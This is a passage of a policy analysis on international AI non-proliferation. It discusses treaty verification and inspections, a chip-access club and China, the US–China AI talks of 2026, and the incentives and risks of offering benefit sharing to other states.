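The treaty's more basic problem is monitoring finished models. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. By late 2026, Claude was reportedly leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. An inspector could therefore confirm that a data centre was only running existing models without knowing whether those models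 were doing prohibited research.

Inspectors would also have to find undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If one in a thousand of the world's chips were unregistered and gathered in one place, they would have the computing power of about 20,000 H100s and could perform the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours.

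The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspections are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop them. The veto would make Washington and Beijing more likely to sign, but they would then have to rely on their own spies and on informants to detect each other's violations.

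### Is a club without China non-proliferation?

Belfield would like all the main AI powers to be in one organisation but expects China to stay out at first. China objects to the chip controls, its relations with the United States are bad, and the allies fear Chinese espionage. The agreement would still let China regain access to chips by meeting known conditions, an option it lacks today.

If Chinese developers took that route, accepting the same rules and inspections as everyone else, and their country could then buy chips, the club's purpose would be to limit a danger. If members still refused to sell, its purpose would be to protect their lead. American policy in 2026 does not fit either description well. The government allows H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue but blocks sales of better chips, and neither decision depends on how safely the buyer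 develops AI.

The United States, home to the largest chip designer, might also fail the test that the club would set for others. Belfield built on an executive order that required developers to report very large training runs, but that order is no longer in force. The US government has since restricted particular models but has not published the standards it uses. It would be awkward for an agency to refuse chips to Saudi Arabia for lacking rules that the United States also lacks.

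A club could also drive the countries it excludes towards China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this criticism of the January 2025 rule that put most countries under chip caps. It warned that India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and others had based their AI plans on getting more computing power, and might turn to Chinese technology and open-source models instead. Belfield's club would at least let a country qualify through its own conduct. But China can offer open-weight models without such conditions, though it can't yet supply enough chips to run them on a large scale.

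O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, but thinks that if China built its own chip industry, the club would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. The allies have the most power to set terms while China still needs their chips, but that is also when China is most likely to see the terms as an attempt to hold it back.

### Would the leaders bind themselves?

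Most of these plans would let the leading AI states keep their frontier models, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Belfield and O'Keefe would at least require these states to regulate their companies. O'Keefe sees two ways this could fail. A government may go easy on a company it regards as a national champion, or it may develop frontier AI itself, and its own army would be harder to regulate than a private laboratory.

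Scher and colleagues ask for much more, because the United States would have to give up its lead. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Each government therefore has little reason to stop unless it is confident that the others will too.

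Scher and colleagues think leaders would accept the treaty if they understood the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far higher than governments tolerate from other technologies. Many experts put the chance at around 10 percent, but these figures are personal judgements. Leaders who accept the figure may still prefer to race if they think the other side will cheat.

Enforcing the treaty against either leader would be extremely difficult. The council needs a unanimous vote to find a violation, so the accused would have to vote against itself. If it refused, the other side could leave the treaty, impose sanctions or sabotage the suspected project. This is close to the mutual threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, although the treaty would give both sides better information and more time to talk first.

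The draft also asks members not to retaliate against a justified strike on their data centres. A nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that promise. Declaring data centres would make them easier to attack, which Scher and colleagues consider an advantage because it would deter cheating. After the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites, other governments may disagree.

They accept that no government is ready to sign, and would begin with measures to build confidence and make AI projects more transparent.

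### The US–China talks of 2026

After a summit between the United States and China in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the Chinese account, the two countries were to keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

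None of these accounts mentions limits on chips, training runs, research or the release of model weights, or a right to inspect the other side's data centres. Requiring human involvement in military decisions would restrict how armies use AI but would not keep AI from spreading. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it.

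The incident channel could be more useful for non-proliferation. If a criminal group stole a model or used one to attack hospitals in both countries, officials would already know whom to call. The channel resembles the modest first steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, and neither side has to slow its own development to use it. The two countries remain rivals over chips, and in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted the foreign data centres where Chinese companies had been renting American chips.

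## What could other states be offered for joining?

Even if the United States and China agreed on limits, a regime would still need to include the countries that host data centres, resell chips or might one day train frontier models. Most of them would be giving up part of a technology that others already have. Proposals therefore usually offer members technology, access, money or training in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made such an offer in Article IV, as Eisenhower had in Atoms for Peace.

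Researchers on AI usually call such offers benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides it into three types: sharing the inputs for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns.

### Why a government might refuse

The United States and China already hold most of what a regime would limit. According to an April 2026 index from the think tank CNAS, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, they control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, come from these two countries. Many governments are paying for national AI projects, but about 70 percent of the projects in the index have a foreign partner,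 usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid depending on American cloud companies often depends on American chips instead.

A government in this position may fear that limits would slow its economic growth. Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring. But Dennis and colleagues point out that AI could do work that companies now send to poorer countries because wages are low there. Those countries might need AI just to keep the income they have.

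How much a state gives up by accepting a limit depends on what the limit covers. Belfield would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, which a 2024 estimate put at about one in 400,000 of all chips. Kenya would give up almost nothing today by promising not to train frontier models, because it could not afford to train one. The United Arab Emirates, France or India would give up much more by making the same promise, because they have money, engineers or large plans for data centres. The regime needs these countries most, so it would have to make its best offers to them, even though they are far from the poorest.

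A second reason to refuse is that the regime could make today's ranking of nations permanent, as the nuclear treaty did with its 1967 cut-off date. Belfield accepts that a chip agreement would attract the same criticism, and thinks Saudi Arabia and the Emirates could resent it. Any country could meet Belfield's test by regulating its developers, which makes it fairer than a cut-off date, but the leading countries would keep their lead in the meantime.

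The third reason is that most governments have had no part in writing the rules. A UN advisory body reviewed seven recent international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. Dennis and colleagues report that only the G7 countries, which have 9 percent of the world's population, took part in all seven, and that 118 countries took part in none. By comparison, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most of the seven initiatives were declarations or principles without legal force, so the excluded countries lost little directly. A chip agreement drafted by the same few governments would matter much more to them.

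### When is joining worth it?

A government's choice can be written as a simple inequality. It should join if

p × A − C > O

A is the value of the promised access if it lasts, and p is the chance that it does. C is the burden of accepting the limits, including inspections and abandoned plans. O is the value of staying out, for example by using open-weight models and whatever chips the country can buy.

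Suppose that A = 100, C = 15 and O = 50. These numbers are invented. Joining is then worthwhile only if 100p − 15 is more than 50, so p must exceed 0.65. Changing one value at a time moves this threshold a good deal:

| Change | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Promised access is worth 130 | 0.50 |
| Limits cost only 5 | 0.55 |
| Staying out is worth 70 | 0.85 |
| Staying out is worth 20 | 0.35 |
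| Losing access after joining costs a further 30 | 0.73 |

Better open-weight models raise the value of staying out, so each strong Chinese release makes an American offer less attractive. The state making the offer can lower that value by threatening to cut off outsiders. Suppose that p is 0.5 and a threat reduces O, the value of staying out, from 50 to 20. The country now joins, because membership is worth 35, but it is worse off than it was before the threat. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could deliberately restrict trade that would otherwise have taken place and then offer to relax the restriction as a "benefit".

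The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave governments a reason to lower their estimate of p. Before then, a government could assume that an American company would keep serving foreign customers for their money. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which should discourage them from withdrawing. The order showed that Washington can override this commercial interest within days.

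Even a small yearly risk of losing access adds up. If a country needs ten uninterrupted years to get any benefit, p falls below 0.65 once the chance of a permanent cut-off exceeds about 4 percent a year (0.958¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If every year of access is equally useful, the country can tolerate a yearly risk of about 8 percent. Nobody can tell from one shutdown of less than three weeks whether the true risk is 1 percent or 10 percent, but foreign governments have little other evidence because Commerce published no criteria.

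The shutdown also left businesses that had built the models into their work briefly worse off than if they had never adopted them (last row of the table). The more useful access becomes, the more a country reorganises its hospitals, banks and ministries around it, and the more harm a sudden loss does.

### GPS and Galileo

Europe faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although GPS was free and most European governments were American allies. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

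Europe's decision makes more sense as insurance than as a way to gain access, because GPS already provided most of that access for free and the chance of losing it was small. Suppose there was a 2 percent chance of a long interruption, which would have cost Europe €1 trillion in disrupted transport, communications and military operations. The expected loss would be €20 billion, enough to justify an expensive second system. These figures are also invented, and European governments wanted the contracts and the prestige as well, but the example shows how even a very reliable ally can be too risky as the only supplier.

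Europe could keep using GPS when it built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, and ordinary phones can now use both. Members of an AI regime would probably do the same, accepting access to American AI while paying for a fallback. It would therefore be much harder to persuade states to join a treaty that banned fallbacks than one that allowed modest ones.

An AI fallback would be less satisfactory than Galileo. A navigation satellite works for many years, and a position fix from a second system is about as useful as one from the first. A country that paid for one frontier AI model would soon have an outdated one, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a final training run at the frontier has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The country could still own a model adequate for routine work, since the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

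### What could members receive?

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* would require the states that gain most from AI to contribute to programmes for other members, especially poorer ones. Recipients would help design these programmes from the start and choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Like the nuclear agency it is modelled on, Belfield's proposed agency would have two duties: to spread the benefits of frontier AI and to make sure that developers build it safely. The main reward for joining would be permission to buy advanced chips, but members would also get help with skills and computing infrastructure.

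The possible offers differ in what they are worth, what dangers they spread and whether the giver can take them back. These ratings are rough:

| Offer | Value to the recipient | Spread of dangerous ability | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High with enough power and engineers | High | Only future deliveries |
| Hosted compute | Fairly high | Medium | Yes, at once |
| Access to closed models | High where people are online | Fairly low | Yes, at once |
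| Model weights | High with enough chips | High | No |
| Money or a share of profits | High, for any purpose | Low | Only future payments |
| Training and local data | Slow but lasting | Low | No |

Chips are the most flexible technical offer, because their owner can train a model, adapt one or run one for the public. That flexibility also makes them risky to give away. Dennis and colleagues stress that chips, data, methods and skilled people depend on one another, so a ministry with a thousand processors and no engineers would gain very little. Permission to buy chips helps only governments that can pay for them, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

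Hosted compute avoids some of these problems because the processors stay in a data centre that the provider controls. The provider can look for signs of a large training run and stop it. Governments could subsidise commercial cloud services or create a shared pool, much as European countries jointly funded the physics laboratory CERN. *Global Compute and National Security* (CNAS, 2025) recommends a similar approach. The United States would keep the most powerful computing at home and with its closest allies, and supply partners elsewhere with less than they would need to compete at the frontier. Those partners would gain useful capacity, but the arrangement would make clear that they rank below the closest allies.

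Access to finished models is the quickest benefit to provide, and many people already have it. Price is one obstacle. In early 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $240 a year, more than a fifth of the average annual income in a country at the World Bank's upper limit for "low-income" ($1,145). Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although customers elsewhere might then pretend to live there. A bigger obstacle is that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 percent were online in 2023. For many countries, cables and electricity would therefore be a better first offer than AI, and they carry hardly any risk of proliferation.

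The country offering AI can also choose how much capability to share. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use such offers in negotiations, suggests sharing models that are one to three generations old or built for a single purpose such as medicine, limiting their speed, and monitoring their use. But if a Chinese company publishes a model only several months behind the American frontier, no country will accept inspections in exchange for an American model two years behind it. A specialised medical system with local data and support could still be worth having.

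Money is the most flexible offer, since recipients can spend it on things unrelated to AI. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, asks AI companies to promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. Another would create a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays the dividends to other countries. Such promises have a poor record. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 met it in 2023. A government offered a share of future profits should probably value it at a small fraction of the stated amount.

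Training and local data projects take longer to produce benefits, but engineers keep their skills even if outside support ends. Cohere's Aya project has collected text in dozens of languages that AI developers had neglected. A national team can use this text to adapt an existing model, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs less than $10 million. The Indian government already supports models trained on Indian languages for health and education. The main risk to the recipient is that the people it trains will emigrate. Reportedly, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still working there in 2022.

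### Safe for the giver, reliable for the recipient

Advanced technology is safer to share if the giver can withdraw it, but that also gives the recipient reason to value it less. Chips and weights are more valuable to a recipient but riskier to share, because the recipient can keep them. O'Keefe warns that a member might accept them and then leave the agreement, in which case the programme would have strengthened a defector. He wants offers that strengthen a member but remain safe if it leaves, and does not yet know how to design them.

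One option is to combine lasting benefits that are not very dangerous, such as money, training, power lines and a modest national data centre, with access to the best models that the giver could withdraw under agreed rules. Members would then lose less if their access were cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open-weight or licensed models for its government and essential services on its own infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $200 million each, equipping 50 countries would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of their figure for building a single one-gigawatt data centre.

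This package would carry some risk, because a few dozen processors can run a strong open-weight model, including one that can attack computer networks. But anyone with that many chips can already run one, and the national centres would be far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The added danger looks small compared with the danger of giving a country tens of thousands of processors.

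The rules for withdrawal matter just as much. The giver could publish its criteria, promise several months' notice except in an emergency, and let the recipient appeal. O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests further ways to make a promise believable:

- start with small steps that either side can reverse
- write the promise into a treaty that Congress ratifies
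- let an international body check that the giver delivers
- place money or other assets in escrow, so that the giver loses them if it breaks the agreement

Small steps are useful because governments judge promises mainly by past conduct. If the United States supplied ten countries without interruption for five years, even during quarrels over trade, its next offer would be much more credible. Escrow works best for limited promises, because no realistic deposit would restrain a government that believed its national survival was at stake.

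The essay also says that all these methods might fail later. A country whose AI had made it overwhelmingly rich and militarily secure could break its promises and lose very little. A rival that expected this would not give up its own programme for any amount of medicine or money. The essay therefore distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. To persuade China to stop developing the most advanced AI, for example, the United States might have to give it some control over how the American systems are used. For a smaller country, a vote on safety tests or on decisions to cut off members may be enough to answer the complaint that others write all the rules.

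### What governments offer in late 2026

The American programme is the largest, and its main purpose is to sell American technology. Groups of companies each propose a package of AI products for foreign buyers. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also said they had too few staff. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department chose 33 groups in November and that their exports will get priority in government reviews. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) The department is also setting up a centre that the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for such exports.

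Rich partners have negotiated larger deals directly. Under an agreement announced in May 2025, the Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for projects that include a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

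Aid to poorer countries has been tiny by comparison. In 2024, the State Department announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for training and wider access. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, approved less than $8 million for purchases of AI technology.

Some of the large deals do require restraint. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, which may well keep chips from reaching Chinese companies. Belfield's condition, by contrast, concerns how safely a country's own developers work. A government could meet the American conditions on China and still let a local company train a dangerous model carelessly.

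Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving sales that companies would pursue anyway. The same criticism applies to non-proliferation, because a country that would get the chips in any case has no reason to accept a new safety rule in return.

American offers also change quickly. In December 2025 Singapore joined the United States and five other countries in signing a declaration on secure technology supply chains (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Ahram Online's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* quotes an American official as saying the group would ensure that its members had "reliable access" to what they need to compete in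 AI. Eleven months later, the United States put Singapore on a list of five countries to which exports of advanced chips now need a licence. The list also includes Brazil, which CNAS had named as a priority partner in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows the Commerce Secretary to add more countries after consulting other officials.

The licences may be justified, since prosecutors have described smuggling through Singapore, and they are not a ban. But a government estimating p would notice how little protection the declaration gave.

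China presents its offer as help for developing countries. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative made shared benefits one of three basic principles and promised support for infrastructure and access to AI products. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. As announced, neither plan required recipients to limit their own training runs or accept inspections. China's most valuable offer may be its published models, which come with no such conditions and can't be taken back by Beijing. O'Keefe expects any American-led club to compete with this help on looser terms, so the club will have to provide something China can't, such as large numbers of good chips.

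The United Nations gives poorer countries a better hearing but has little technology of its own to offer. Its agencies support uses of AI in health and development, and in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution encouraging cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure. The resolution is not binding and does not make help conditional on restraint. UN members also agreed in 2024 to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues think could become a place to negotiate benefit sharing, although UN processes are often slow. Recipients could use it to settle what they want and which conditions they would accept, but the United States, China and a few chip-producing countries would still have to supply most of the technology.

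A bargain that exchanges AI access for safety rules is still mostly a proposal. One version, by Oxford researchers, is *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous abilities. Treating non-proliferation as part of benefit sharing makes sense for abilities such as designing pathogens, since poor countries would suffer badly in a pandemic. It is less convincing for limits on ordinary commercial AI, where the country accepting the limit bears most of the burden.

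### Could the help make things worse?

Sharing AI could spread the dangers the regime is meant to contain. More people would be able to misuse the technology, and more companies would compete at the frontier, where each might cut back on safety tests to keep up. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical models in which sharing technology can start a race, because a country that was too far behind to compete now thinks it can win. Some governments used civilian nuclear assistance in weapons programmes, which gives this objection some weight.

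The best reply is that most of the benefits do not require the most dangerous inputs. A farmer who wants advice on crop disease needs a phone, a connection and a model that understands the local language, not the weights of a system that can find flaws in operating systems. Governments can also share tools that mainly protect people, such as software that detects disease outbreaks or repairs security flaws. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data that helps satellites avoid collisions. This reply works well for the poorest countries, but it will not satisfy the Emirates or India, which want an AI industry as well as AI products.

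Conditions could also make dependence worse. A provider might require recipient countries to use only its cloud services, or forbid them to develop competing models. Dennis and colleagues report that technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, often came with patent terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt what they received. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, find a similar pattern in health, where poorer countries provide genetic samples for research but usually don't get the resulting products. They expect AI benefit sharing to follow the same course if the United States and China control it.

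Supporters can answer that countries without AI of their own are already dependent, and that a written agreement could at least give them rights. A customer of an American AI company had no such rights in June 2026. Whether a treaty improves on this depends on its terms. A country that may change suppliers, keep open-weight models and train its own specialists is less exposed than one that has promised to use a single provider. Large buyers have the best chance of getting such terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, and suggest that regional alliances could give smaller countries similar bargaining power.
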